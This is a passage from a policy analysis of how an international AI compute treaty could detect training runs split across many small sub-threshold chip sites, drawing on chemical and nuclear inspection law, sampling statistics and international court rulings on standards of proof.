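Independent courts do make a difference, but they probably help more with leaks than with verdicts. American courts are cautious where elected officials have strong preferences, and Goldsmith and Levinson give foreign affairs as an example. Secrecy laws may also keep the evidence from a judge. If the legislature has authorised the project or exempted it from the offence, there is no domestic crime for even a brave judge to convict anyone of.

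This would cause trouble in a treaty between the United States and China, where courts answer to the Communist Party. Each side would have reason to worry about the other, but a newspaper or a lawsuit would probably be more likely to expose an American secret than a Chinese one. An American negotiator might therefore ask for more inspections in China than in the United States, and it is hard to see why China would agree.

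### The President's exception

American law on chemical weapons inspections shows that a country with strong courts can still leave its government a way to avoid them. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons worldwide, lets a member request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a place where it suspects a breach. The United States implements the convention through a 1998 act, published in govinfo's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*.

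The act is fairly strict with private owners. Under section 6726, no person may wilfully refuse, disrupt or delay an authorised inspection. If an owner withholds consent to a challenge inspection, however, the US government must first get a criminal search warrant from a judge, which requires sworn evidence of probable cause. The government must give the judge whatever the international inspectorate has supplied about why it chose the site, along with the requesting state's evidence or reasons. The warrant specifies the areas the inspectors may enter and the documents and computers they may examine or seize.

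Section 6727 is a single sentence that allows the President to deny a request to inspect any facility in the United States if he determines that the inspection may threaten national security interests. It mentions no warrant, judge or standard of evidence. The closest thing to a check in the neighbouring sections is a partly classified annual report to committees of Congress, which must include the number of inspections in the country.

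A chemical company that turned inspectors away would therefore break the law, but the President could lawfully refuse them entry to the same plant. The exception covers "any facility", so he could use it to protect a private plant as well as a military one. His decision would settle the matter under US law but would not excuse the country under the convention, because a state can't normally use its own law to justify breaking a treaty.

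Governments have ordinary reasons to keep foreigners out of some buildings, so none of this is evidence that the United States has hidden chemical weapons. But those reasons would apply at least as strongly to military and intelligence data centres, which are obvious places to put a covert training project. If Congress copied the exception into a law on AI inspections, an American company with 15 suspicious rooms would have to open them, but a government agency might not have to.

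### What works against a state

Rahman also rated six countermeasures to split training runs, first against evaders that are not states and then against states:

| Countermeasure | Against non-state evaders | Against states |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low |
| Limits on internet bandwidth | High | Low |
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium |
| Memory threshold of 1,280 gigabytes | Medium | Medium |
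| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low |

These ratings are one author's judgments. There is no data on how well the measures work against a real evader, and Rahman doesn't define how much protection "medium" means. The two measures that fall from high to low need the government's help, because it would have to protect the whistleblowers and enforce the bandwidth limits on its own buildings. Challenge inspections hold their rating, presumably because foreigners start them and take part in them, though a government can still obstruct the visit.

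The chip registry partly fails when the evader is a state. In the version Rahman describes, a chip would have to answer coded messages from servers at known locations. Signals can't travel faster than light, so the delay before each answer limits how far away the chip can be. If many chips stopped answering at once, the authorities would know something was wrong. An evader could get around this by using chips that were never registered, but doing so on a large scale would take smuggling or a chip factory, and states are better placed than companies to arrange either. The method also requires features that most existing chips lack, and a state may already own many such chips.

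Rahman's simulation assumes that the evader is a well-resourced developer and that the governing body is actively looking for it, using satellite images, power and water records, and physical inspections. When the government is the evader, its own agencies won't look, and much of that work falls to foreigners with less access. Rahman compares the search for suspicious chip purchases to the way banks and investigators uncover structured cash, and considers purchases on this scale easy to detect when the buyers are private and operate in market economies. A state may meet neither condition.

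Rahman concedes that no available tool can defeat a determined state by itself, but thinks that together they would make covert projects visible again. The idea is sound if the tools fail independently. Suppose three independent tools each have a 40 per cent chance of exposing a project. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.6^3, or about 78 per cent. But one government may be able to weaken several tools at once. If it falsifies the registry and frightens the staff, only the third tool is left and the chance falls back to 40 per cent. Combining tools therefore helps most when different parties control them.

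Scher and colleagues concede that a country could undermine its own round-up of chips, so their MIRI draft supports independent efforts by the United States and China to gather information about each other. American and Chinese intelligence agencies would in effect serve as the separate reporter that a structuring offence relies on, which is missing when the state is the evader.

### Four kinds of evader

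So far the evader has been either a private company or the state, but the cases in between may be the most common. Suppose a foreign inspector finds forty rooms with 15 chips each, all registered to an ordinary technology company. There are at least four possible explanations.

| Evader | People who could report it | What the prosecutor is likely to do |
|---|---|---|
| A company hiding from its government | Suppliers, cloud companies, staff | Prosecute |
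| A company that its government tolerates | The same people, but officials ignore them | Nothing, unless the government changes its mind |
| A company that its government directs | Staff and contractors, under orders of secrecy | Nothing, or prosecute for show |
| A government agency | Vetted officials | Nothing |

If the company is hiding from its government, all five parts of the offence work roughly as they do for cash. The government wants to find the rooms, and the inspector's best option may be to give it her evidence. That alone is a good reason for a treaty to require its members to have a structuring offence, since private evasion would remain a problem even if every government were honest.

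A tolerated company is more awkward. The law already defines the offence and the evidence may be easy to get, but officials prefer not to investigate, perhaps because they value the company's taxes or hope to benefit from its model. The government has not given an order and may not know exactly what the company is doing. Its position is the least stable of the four because it can begin a prosecution as soon as ignoring the offence becomes more embarrassing than acting. Evidence from abroad may create that embarrassment, especially if it becomes public.

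When the government directs the company, the offence becomes a formality, because the prosecutor and the offender both answer to that government. But a company usually leaves more evidence than a ministry, because it has contracts, accountants and perhaps foreign customers, and not all of its employees joined to keep state secrets. The law of attribution determines how much direction makes the company's conduct the state's own.

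The offence is hardest to enforce against a government agency. The agency's budget may be secret, its staff vetted, and its buildings inside military bases. The offence may not even apply to it. American courts normally presume that the word "person" in a statute doesn't include the government, so a law against structuring by "any person" might cover individual officials but not the agency that employs them.

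The inspector can't tell these cases apart by looking at the rooms. She might learn something by giving her evidence to the government and watching what it does. If months pass without charges, the company probably wasn't fooling an honest government, though a slow or incompetent prosecutor could also explain the delay. A quick prosecution is harder to interpret, because a government caught directing a company has good reason to claim that the company acted alone and put its managers on trial. The managers might go to prison for structuring while the officials who gave the orders look for new rooms.

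## What counts as a violation for an inspector

A foreign inspector who can't rely on the host government's prosecutors can still report what she finds to the other parties. But her report carries weight only if something about the room breaks the treaty, and a room with 15 chips is lawful by itself when the threshold is 16. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* examines ten ways to detect two kinds of violation, unauthorised training and unauthorised data centres. A split project can involve forbidden training without a single forbidden data centre, so drafters have to decide what else an inspector should count or look for. They have at least four options:

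| Rule | What breaks it | What the inspector can report about the 15-chip room |
|---|---|---|
| Limit per site | More than 16 H100-equivalents in one place | 15 chips and no violation |
| Limit on networked chips | Chips in several places that work together and exceed 16 in total | Signs of joint work, and a violation once she has identified another room |
| National total | A sum across the whole country that exceeds a fixed limit | 15 chips to add to the sum |
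| Anti-dispersal duty | A state that splits, moves or reassigns chips so that they escape the threshold | Where the chips came from and when they arrived |

The limit per site is the easiest to check and the least useful here. If a ministry runs 700 rooms that are each under the limit, an inspector could visit all of them and correctly find no violation. A limit on networked chips makes the same rooms unlawful if they work together, but the inspector then has to find the connection. A national total applies whether or not the rooms are connected, although no single room can breach it on its own. The anti-dispersal duty depends on the chips' history, and perhaps on why they were dispersed. The inspector can't see either by looking at the racks.

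Under the MIRI draft, inspectors pass relevant information to the Executive Council, which decides whether a violation has occurred. Since the council needs consensus, the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself. Inspectors therefore contribute most by reporting facts that plainly meet the treaty's definition of a breach, because the other parties can judge those facts even if the council is deadlocked.

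### How the MIRI draft defines a cluster

The draft combines a limit per site with a limit on networked chips. Article II.16 defines a covered chip cluster as any set of AI chips, or any networked cluster, with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s. Chips form a networked cluster if they are in the same place, if the connections between their machines total more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they are networked to perform workloads together.

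The drafters can't have meant "any set of AI chips" literally, because Article V.2 lets small holdings stay outside declared facilities. Read literally, the phrase would make fifteen chips in Shanghai and fifteen in Xi'an a set of thirty, so any country with more than 16 chips would have a covered cluster. The drafters' examples are of equipment kept together, such as three servers with eight H100s each in one building. But the definition doesn't say how close together chips have to be to share a location, so it is unclear whether two neighbouring buildings on a campus count as one site.

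Scher and colleagues chose 25 gigabits per second because it is faster than ordinary internet connections outside data centres. This threshold works well for a conventional supercomputer split between two halls, since the halves would still need a very fast link. But the rooms in Rahman's simulation were connected at 100 megabits per second, 250 times slower. Only the words "networked to perform workloads together" apply to a run like that. They set no numerical threshold, so the inspector has to find out what the chips were doing and with which other chips.

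Rahman doubts that a regulator who found one room could always prove that it belonged to a larger operation. Scher and Thiergart had already warned that checking whether each data centre has enough chips for a large run is imprecise, because chips in distant places can be used together. They gave the hypothetical example of a run split between 20 data centres at 30 per cent extra cost, which they said a state could easily afford. They concluded that even modest progress in distributed training could force an agreement to rely on very invasive monitoring.

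### The memory limit of April 2026

As first written, Article II.16 measured only computing capacity, so the holder of a small room could deny that it belonged to a larger operation. The inspector needed a violation she could establish from inside a single room. A stronger ban on larger operations would not have helped, because the draft already banned them.

MIRI responded by adding the memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes that Rahman recommends. Some older chips have a lot of memory for their speed. According to Rahman's hardware tables, fifty of NVIDIA's A100 chips have just under 16 H100-equivalents of computing capacity but 4,000 gigabytes of memory. Under the old definition, a room with fifty A100s was lawful unless the inspector could show that it was connected to others. The new definition allows at most 16 A100s in a room, so a room with fifty is an undeclared cluster, and she can report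 a violation as soon as she has counted the chips.

A room of 15 H100s, with 80 gigabytes of memory each and 1,200 in total, is still below the limit, so its holder can deny everything as before. MIRI says the change closes the loophole, but this seems too strong. The change makes a project split among the smallest rooms larger and more expensive, but it doesn't make any of the rooms unlawful. MIRI estimates that it would nearly double the cost of a frontier-scale model, a larger increase than Rahman gives for a run of 10^25 operations.

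*The Closing Window* (2026), an analysis of how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, more cautiously suggests that a memory limit might be enough. If it isn't, governments could lower the permitted size of unmonitored clusters, though this would make tracking chips harder and more intrusive. They could also ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though competent evaders might defeat this, or they could give the task to intelligence agencies.

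The rest of the MIRI draft does not yet fully reflect the change. Its appendix on locating chips still defines a covered cluster by computing capacity alone, and its notes on definitions still describe memory as less important than speed. A state accused of holding too much memory would quote both passages, so negotiators would have to correct them.

### Duties on the state itself

Article V of the draft has four clauses that could apply to scattered rooms whether or not they are networked.

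Article V.1(c) forbids a state from keeping AI chips in so many locations that monitoring them all is infeasible. The state's motives don't matter, so 2,000 rooms might be too many even if each had an innocent explanation. But the clause gives no number. It also belongs to a paragraph about declared facilities, and Article V.2 expressly excludes small holdings from those, so a state could argue that its 15-chip rooms don't count. The clause also allows the technical body to ask a state to move its chips into a smaller number of monitored facilities. This may be its most useful part, because a refusal to comply with a written request would be easy to establish even if lawyers couldn't agree on whether 2,000 rooms are too many.

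Article V.2 lets small holdings stay where they are on several conditions, one of which is that nobody rotates them among sites to defeat monitoring. Suppose an inspector records the serial numbers of 15 chips in March and finds the same chips in another city in June. She can report that they moved, but to find a violation of this clause she also needs to know why. Under Article V.6, the reason may not matter. It requires a state to give 14 days' notice of any planned transfer of AI chips, at home or abroad, and to wait for the technical body's approval. If "any" includes chips in small holdings, an unannounced move is a violation whatever the reason. If the article covers only declared clusters, she still has to establish the purpose of the move. The drafters could settle this by stating whether Article V.6 applies to small holdings.

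Article V.3 comes closest to a ban on structuring by states. During the first 120 days, each state must bring its covered clusters into declared facilities, and it must not "disaggregate, conceal, or otherwise reassign chips" to evade this duty, or to cause a set of chips that would have been a covered cluster to stop being one. A week before the deadline, a ministry might move 600 chips from one hall into forty rooms, with 15 chips in each. Old sales records and serial numbers could show that the chips had been in the hall, and inspectors could find them in the rooms. Whether this evidence proves a breach depends on the phrase "to cause". The evidence is enough if the phrase refers to the result, but if it refers to an aim, someone also has to show what the ministry was trying to do.

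A ministry that bought its chips for forty separate rooms would be harder to catch than one that broke up an existing cluster. The inspector might do better to look at the chips' age than to argue that they "would have been" a covered cluster without the treaty, since that argument rests on a hypothetical purchase. Article VI has inspectors follow every new AI chip from the factory until its owner installs it in a declared cluster. A chip made after the treaty began that turns up in an undeclared room therefore needs explaining, even if the room is small. This evidence isn't quite conclusive, because the draft's commentary expects some small private sales. It would become more useful with time, because AI chips typically last only a few years and an evader would have to replace them.

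None of the draft's fifteen articles limits the total number of chips a state may have outside declared facilities. The closest provision is Article VI.7, which allows but does not require the Executive Council to limit annual production of AI chips, and it concerns new chips, wherever they go. A state could have any number of unconnected 15-chip rooms without exceeding any numerical limit in the treaty, as long as it had not broken up a cluster to fill them.

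Scher and colleagues considered a stricter rule for private citizens who might build a cluster out of "loose" chips, under which a treaty could require the registration of every such chip and every sale. They decided against it because they expect few chips to be missing once states have catalogued their clusters, and because whistleblowers might report new clusters. This reasoning is reasonable for private citizens but less convincing for a government that did the cataloguing itself and wanted some chips to go missing.

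### State-wide sums for uranium and nerve agents

Arms control treaties have used national totals for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear material in states that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. Under its model for these agreements, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), a state accepts inspection of all nuclear material in peaceful use within its territory, under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere. Small quantities are covered unless the state asks for an exemption, whereas the MIRI draft excludes small sets of chips from the start.

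Paragraph 37 of the IAEA model limits these exemptions to a total of one kilogram of plutonium and enriched uranium per state. Uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more counts as its weight multiplied by its enrichment, so five kilograms at 20 per cent use up the whole allowance. (The H100-equivalent similarly puts different makes of chip on a common scale.) A state cannot exempt more by dividing its material among ten laboratories, because the limit applies to the state as a whole.

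The IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (1997) has a reporting rule for uranium and thorium that are not yet pure enough to enrich or make into fuel. Article 2.a.(vi) requires a state to report every location with more than ten tonnes of such uranium. The state must also add up the uranium at all other locations that have more than one tonne each, and report the total if it exceeds ten tonnes. A state with four tonnes in each of twelve warehouses would have nothing to report if the ten-tonne limit applied only to individual sites, but under this rule it must report its total of 48 tonnes.

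The one-tonne floor saves officials from counting every small stock, but it also lets a state hide uranium by spreading it across many stores. Sixty stores with 0.9 tonnes each hold 54 tonnes, and this part of the rule doesn't count any of them. The same article partly makes up for this by counting trade. If a state imports uranium for non-nuclear purposes in several shipments of less than ten tonnes, it has to report them once they total more than ten tonnes in a year, whichever countries they came from. Exports also add up over a year, but separately for each destination. This is similar to how a bank adds up a customer's transactions over a business day.

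The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further, because it limits a country's total. Schedule 1 is its list of the most dangerous chemicals, including nerve agents such as sarin. A member may have them only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and no more than one tonne in the whole country at any time. A laboratory that makes less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine doesn't have to declare its output, but that output still counts towards the tonne, so a state can't escape the limit by spreading production across many small laboratories.

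An AI treaty could copy this arrangement. Each state would declare every site above 16 H100-equivalents, as in the MIRI draft. It would also report a single total for all its smaller sites, perhaps leaving out those with only one or two chips, and promise to keep that total below a fixed limit. The 15-chip room would remain lawful, but its chips would count toward the total.

Under the IAEA protocol, inspectors can also raise a "question or inconsistency" when a state's information is incomplete or doesn't fit together, even if they have not found a violation. The state must have a chance to explain before the agency draws any conclusion. Inspectors can also ask about places outside a site that they think might be functionally related to it. With both powers, the inspector in the 15-chip room could report that the state's figures include no chips in that town, and ask what goes on in a similar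 room across the river. The rules on proof would determine how sure she must be before accusing the state of a violation.

### Counting chips that nobody has seen

With a national total, inspectors can look for missing chips without knowing where they are. They start with the number of chips that entered the country, then subtract those that have left or been destroyed and those they can count in declared facilities. The rest should be in small sites.

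Suppose manufacturers' records show deliveries of 1,000,000 H100-equivalents to a country. Inspectors have certified that 40,000 of them were exported or destroyed, and they count 920,000 in declared facilities. That leaves 40,000 unaccounted for. If the treaty allows 20,000 outside declared facilities, the country seems to be 20,000 over the limit, enough to fill more than 1,300 rooms with 15 chips each.

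Both large figures contain errors. Suppose the typical error is 2 per cent (20,000) for deliveries and 0.5 per cent (4,600) for the declared stock. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives about 20,500. The apparent excess is then no larger than a typical error, and an honest country exactly at its limit would show an excess at least this large about one time in six. If better records cut the error in deliveries to 0.5 per cent, the combined error falls to about 6,800, and it would show such an excess only about one time in 600.

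Current records are much worse than this. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China without naming owners and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown holders. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. That range is more than a hundred times as wide as the combined error in the better version of the example. A treaty that limited national totals would therefore need a long first stage in which states reconciled old sales records, and the parties would probably have to set a generous first limit.

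Even good accounts would not reveal a small project. In Rahman's simulation, a run of 10^25 operations needed 34 sites with a total of about 540 H100-equivalents, less than a tenth of the 6,800 error. A run of 10^26 needed 4,706 sites with about 75,000, which would be hard to miss. A national total is therefore a reasonable safeguard against a very large dispersed project, but it can't be the only rule.

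It would also correct a mismatch between what counts as a violation and what counts as a successful search. Koopmanschap and Barten write that undetected chips can violate an agreement if their combined computing exceeds the threshold, yet they count a search as successful when no single facility above the threshold remains unknown. A search that missed 700 rooms of 15 chips each would count as successful, even though the chips' combined computing would violate the agreement.

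### Sixty visits to two thousand rooms

Inspectors could also visit small sites at random. Suppose, for illustration, that they know of 2,000 small sites in a country and visit 60 in a year. If k of the 2,000 are taking part in a covert run, the chance that at least one visit reaches a participating site is about 1 − (1 − k/2,000)^60.

Reaching a site is not the same as recognising it, because a participating room may look like any other. If inspectors recognise only one participating site in five, each visit has a fifth of its former chance of success, and the formula becomes 1 − (1 − 0.2k/2,000)^60. The results are as follows:

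| Participating sites | Chance of reaching at least one | Chance of recognising at least one | Chance of a violation under a limit per site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 6% | 0% |
| 100 | 95% | 45% | 0% |

The last column is zero because every room has 15 chips and the limit is 16. Inspectors would have no breach to report, no matter how many visits they made or how good they were at spotting links. The other columns depend on a rule about networked chips or dispersal, under which a recognised link matters.

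Inspectors can estimate a national total from random visits even if they never recognise a link. Suppose the 60 rooms contain an average of nine H100-equivalents, with a standard deviation of five. The inspectors can then estimate that all 2,000 rooms contain about 18,000, give or take about 2,500, at 95 per cent confidence. If the government had declared a total of 12,000, they could report an inconsistency without finding anything wrong in any particular room.

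The main weakness of these calculations is that they assume the participating sites are on the list. If 50 of the 100 are missing, the chance of reaching one of the others falls to 78 per cent. If all 100 are missing, the chance is zero, and a careful government would try to keep them all off the list. The IAEA learned of this weakness in Iraq, which had a secret weapons programme despite a full inspection agreement. The agency's inspectors had concentrated mainly on the nuclear material that states declared. The discovery of Iraq's programme was one of the reasons for the 1997 protocol.

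The MIRI draft doesn't require a list of small sites, so inspectors would have to build one from sales records and intelligence. If a treaty did require small sites to register, a state could leave a covert room off the list to avoid the random visits that registered sites might receive. But anyone who found the room could then report a clear violation without having to show what the chips were for or which other rooms they worked with. For a room with 15 chips, a registration requirement would be a bigger change than the memory limit.

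The draft also allows too few visits for much random sampling. Challenge inspections require credible information and the Executive Council's consensus, and a country need not accept more than 20 a year unless the council changes the limit. The article on challenge inspections doesn't provide for random ones, though MIRI's April 2026 announcement mentions them. With 20 random visits instead of 60, the chance of reaching at least one of 100 participating sites falls from 95 to 64 per cent. If only ten sites are participating, it falls from 26 to 10 per cent.

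### Clear numbers and tests of purpose

Scher and colleagues defend numerical limits by arguing that treaties often use them to avoid disputes over what words mean. Their example is a 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Similarly, an inspector who finds 17 undeclared H100s where the limit is 16 can report a violation without having to prove intent.

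With a clear limit, an evader also knows exactly how much is safe. Inspectors would struggle to treat a room just below the limit as suspicious in itself, much as the US tax service did with bank deposits, because the MIRI draft's limit coincides with an ordinary purchase. The draft's examples include servers with eight H100s. Two of those make 16, which is still lawful because the draft covers only holdings greater than 16, so many honest laboratories would be exactly at the limit. A holding of 15 would be slightly more unusual, but one broken chip would explain it.

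The technical body could respond by lowering the limit. Under Article III, its director-general may change the size of a covered cluster at once if inaction would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. A sudden cut from 16 chips to 8 would turn every 15-chip room into an undeclared cluster, and a government with 700 of them would have to declare them, break them up or risk detection. The cut would also turn every innocent laboratory with two servers into an undeclared cluster, and the evader could adapt again by using twice as many rooms of half the size.

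A test of purpose applies to rooms of any size, so a state can't escape it by using smaller ones. It also protects laboratories that chose their size without the treaty in mind. But the inspector needs evidence of motive, which is the kind of evidence a government can most easily withhold.

Drafters can reduce the difficulty by presuming purpose from facts an inspector can check. The MIRI draft does this for training. Article II.2 treats any unauthorised AI development that exceeds the training limits as aimed at superintelligence, whatever the developer says. A similar clause for dispersal could treat a state's small sites as one covered cluster if together they exceeded its national total, unless the state explained them. Inspectors would then have to establish the sum, and the state would have to supply any innocent explanation, which it is better placed to know. The treaty would still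 have to specify whose chips count, since a government will want to exclude those owned by a university or a private company.

Some critics would object that this amounts to counting every computer in the country. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports Mueller's argument that AI computing is just distributed computing, so governing it would require total control of distributed computing infrastructure, which he considers unrealistic at best. The paper describes this as the strongest sceptical position in the literature and accepts that large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade if distributed training keeps improving.

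The objection is strong against any rule that requires inspectors to know what every chip is doing, as the phrase about networked workloads nearly does. It is weaker against a national total, which requires them only to count specialised chips from a few manufacturers. A floor of one or two H100-equivalents would exempt almost all private owners. But as algorithms improve and small sites become more useful, negotiators would have to lower both the floor and the total, and the count would gradually come to resemble what Mueller describes.

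Small projects remain the hardest to write a rule for. The seven rooms that could match DeepSeek-V3 in Rahman's simulation would hold about 110 H100-equivalents in total. That is smaller than the error in any national total, and inspectors visiting 60 of 2,000 sites at random would have less than a one-in-five chance of reaching any of the seven. A duty to register small sites, or to announce every movement of chips, would at least make each hidden room unlawful by itself, so an inspector who found one would not have to find the other six to show a violation.

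## Proof when the accused controls the sites

Suppose an inspector has found two unregistered rooms with 15 chips each, and the country's accounts include 40,000 H100-equivalents that nobody can locate. The government says it did not know about the rooms and that the accounts must be wrong. The other parties cannot search government files to settle the matter, so they have to decide what to believe, and the outcome may depend as much on the rules of proof as on the evidence.

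The standard of proof is how sure the decision-makers must be before they find a violation. The burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence does not meet that standard. A presumption lets the decision-makers treat one fact as shown once someone has proved another. For example, a treaty could presume that any unregistered room belongs to the government, and then the inspector would only have to prove that the room was unregistered. If the presumption is rebuttable, the government can answer it with its own evidence.

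Negotiators can change any of these without changing the others. Criminal courts place the burden on the prosecution and set a high standard, proof beyond reasonable doubt, because a wrongful prison sentence is a terrible mistake. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it was better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer.

Blackstone's ratio implies a minimum probability of guilt for a finding. Let F be the harm done by a false finding, M the harm done by missing a real violation, and p the probability of guilt. A finding does less expected harm than no finding when p is greater than F / (F + M). If F is ten times M, as the ratio suggests, p must exceed 10/11, or about 91 per cent. If the two mistakes are equally bad, p must exceed 50 per cent. If the only consequence is an inspection, and a needless inspection does a quarter of the harm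 of a missed violation, p only has to exceed 20 per cent. Courts rarely put numbers on their standards, but the formula shows why the standard should depend on the consequences of a finding.

Criminal courts can require a high standard of proof partly because the police can search offices and compel witnesses to testify. A foreign inspector usually can't. When the accused holds the evidence, the criminal standard may be unreachable, and a government that destroys its records improves its chances of acquittal. But negotiators can't solve the problem just by lowering the standard, because an honest government that keeps military secrets may look much like a guilty one.

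### Mines in the Corfu Channel

On 22 October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, in a channel that the Royal Navy had swept two years earlier. British minesweepers returned three weeks later and cut 22 recently laid mines. Britain then had to prove what Albania had done, or at least known, on a coast that Albania controlled.

Britain suggested to the International Court of Justice (1949) that Albania had laid the mines itself, but hardly tried to prove it, as Albania said it had no navy. Britain also argued that two Yugoslav ships had laid them with Albania's agreement. Kovacic, a naval officer, testified that he had seen mines being loaded onto two Yugoslav minesweepers shortly before the explosions. The Court held that his testimony didn't prove where the mines had gone, and that such a serious charge required more certainty.

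Britain's last argument was that Albania must have known about the mines, whoever laid them. The International Court of Justice refused to infer this from Albania's control of its waters alone. It said that control neither makes a state prima facie responsible nor shifts the burden of proof. But a state can't simply plead ignorance when another state asks for an explanation. And because exclusive control may make direct proof impossible, the victim is entitled to "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence", in the words of the Court's summary of the case.

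The Court gave Britain more ways to meet the standard of proof but did not lower it. The Court's inferences still had to leave "no room for reasonable doubt".

Two groups of facts were enough, one of which concerned Albania's behaviour. Albania had watched the channel closely, and its coastal guns had fired towards British cruisers in May. When the minefield was discovered, Albania protested strongly about the British sweep but not about the mines, even though someone had apparently laid them in its waters without permission. It also held no inquiry, whereas Greece set one up at once.

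The other facts concerned what lookouts could see and hear. The Court's experts estimated that laying the mines took at least two hours, with the minelayers passing about 500 metres from the shore. On a moonless night, the experts ran a blacked-out motor ship past a lookout post on the coast. Observers heard its engine at 1,800 metres and could see it at up to 1,900. Although the Court never established who had laid the mines, it concluded that nobody could have done so without Albania's knowledge, and held Albania responsible for failing to warn the ships.

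An inspector could copy this approach if she found something a government could hardly have missed. Fifteen H100s draw about 10 kilowatts at full power, which an electricity company might easily mistake for the demand of a small business such as a bakery. One such room is therefore weak evidence of what the government knew, but several thousand, all supplied through a state importer, would be much stronger. She could also test the government's claim of ignorance, much as the Court's experts did, by asking whether its customs records would normally show a purchase of that size.

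Britain had swept the minefield without Albania's consent. The Court held that this violated Albanian sovereignty but still relied on the mines as evidence. The ruling gives some hope to an inspector whose best evidence comes from a foreign spy, though one case is weak support for a general rule.

### The blacked-out minutes

The same court was much more demanding when Bosnia accused Serbia of genocide during the war of 1992 to 1995. Serbia had supplied records of its Supreme Defence Council but blacked out passages it said were military secrets. Bosnia wanted the full text and argued that Serbia's refusal should shift the burden of proof on some points.

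The International Court of Justice (2007) didn't order Serbia to produce the documents and left the burden of proof on Bosnia. It pointed out that Bosnia already had extensive evidence from the United Nations tribunal for war crimes in the former Yugoslavia. That tribunal could require states to help it obtain documents and testimony. An AI inspectorate would probably have no such tribunal to supply it with evidence, so the treaty itself would need to give it similar powers.

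Bosnia and Serbia also disagreed about the standard of proof. Bosnia argued that because the case concerned a treaty breach, the Court should ask only what was more likely than not. Serbia wanted proof beyond reasonable doubt. The Court required "fully conclusive" evidence both of the acts and of their attribution to Serbia. Attribution also depended on how closely Serbia controlled the forces involved. For the separate claim that Serbia had failed to prevent genocide, the Court required proof at "a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation".

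The Court did not find that Serbia had committed genocide, but it held that Serbia had failed to prevent the massacre at Srebrenica. In both cases, the Court held the accused state responsible for breaching a duty to act rather than for committing the act itself. Drafters of an AI treaty could include a duty to prevent covert projects on a state's territory, because a breach of that duty would be easier to prove than an allegation that the state was running such a project.

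Bosnia had also asked the Court to infer genocidal intent from a pattern of acts. The Court said a pattern could prove such intent only if nothing else could explain it. By that test, 40 rooms with 15 chips each prove very little about purpose, because a chain of clinics might have the same pattern.

The Court reserved its strictest standard, fully conclusive proof, for charges of exceptional gravity such as genocide. Judges may well demand the same proof if an inspector accuses a government of trying to build artificial superintelligence, which the MIRI draft describes as a threat to everyone alive. A late or missing chip declaration is a far less serious charge, so she has a better chance if the treaty lets her allege only that the government failed to declare some chips.

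### When inspectors cannot verify

The IAEA can avoid much of this difficulty. Its Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states, can respond to a suspected breach by two legal routes. *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* describes the first, under Article XII.C of the agency's statute, in which inspectors report non-compliance to the director general, who passes the report to the Board for a formal finding. The second is under paragraph 19 of the agency's 1972 model agreement, INFCIRC/153.

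Under paragraph 19, which the Arms Control Association's *Defining Noncompliance* quotes, the Board can act when inspectors are "not able to verify" the absence of diversion, meaning the use of inspected nuclear material for weapons. The Board can therefore act without deciding that the state cheated, as long as it finds that the inspectors can't rule cheating out. The inspectors themselves hold most of the evidence for that finding.

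This comes close to reversing the burden of proof, but paragraph 19 has safeguards. The Board must consider how much assurance the inspections have already provided and give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it. UNIDIR (2020), the UN's institute for disarmament research, explains that the agency also has several ways to ask for clarification before it reports a concern to the Board. The relation between the two routes is not entirely clear, however. VCDNP (2022), a research centre in Vienna, notes that differences in wording between the agency's basic documents have led to debate about what non-compliance means.

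In Syria, the Board relied on an undeclared building at a desert site called Dair Alzour. Israel bombed the building in September 2007, and Syria then cleared the ruins. Inspectors visited once, in June 2008, and found particles of processed uranium that didn't match anything Syria had declared. Syria said the uranium came from Israeli missiles and refused further visits. In May 2011 the director general concluded that the building was "very likely" a nuclear reactor.

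On 9 June 2011 the Board found Syria in non-compliance by 17 votes to 6, with 11 abstentions. It cited Syria for building an undeclared reactor and failing to supply design information, but did not accuse it of making a bomb. A finding of "very likely" would probably not have satisfied the judges in the Bosnia case, but the Board needed only a majority of governments willing to act on it.

The finding against Iran took longer. Inspectors had detected man-made uranium particles at several sites Iran hadn't declared. IAEA (2023) records that the Board called on Iran in June 2022 to resolve the outstanding questions, was told in November that there had been no progress, and then declared the matter "essential and urgent". On 12 June 2025, the Board found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions.

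That resolution used both routes. The Board found that Iran's repeated failure to cooperate fully over undeclared material and activities amounted to non-compliance. It also found that the agency's inability to verify that there had been no diversion raised questions for the UN Security Council. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, said soon afterwards that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon. His statement is compatible with the Board's finding, though many people who heard only one would have been misled.

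Iran suspended cooperation with the agency in July 2025, after Israel and the United States had bombed its nuclear sites. Before the attacks, the agency had estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. In November 2025 it reported that it had been unable to check this stock for five months, and the Board demanded an account of it. By then, the agency could not verify the stock partly because of the bombing. Paragraph 19 does not distinguish between a state that blocks inspectors and one whose records and buildings someone else has destroyed.

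Copying the paragraph into a chip treaty would also leave every country with a large stock of chips permanently open to a finding, because even good national accounts are too imprecise to rule out a small covert project.

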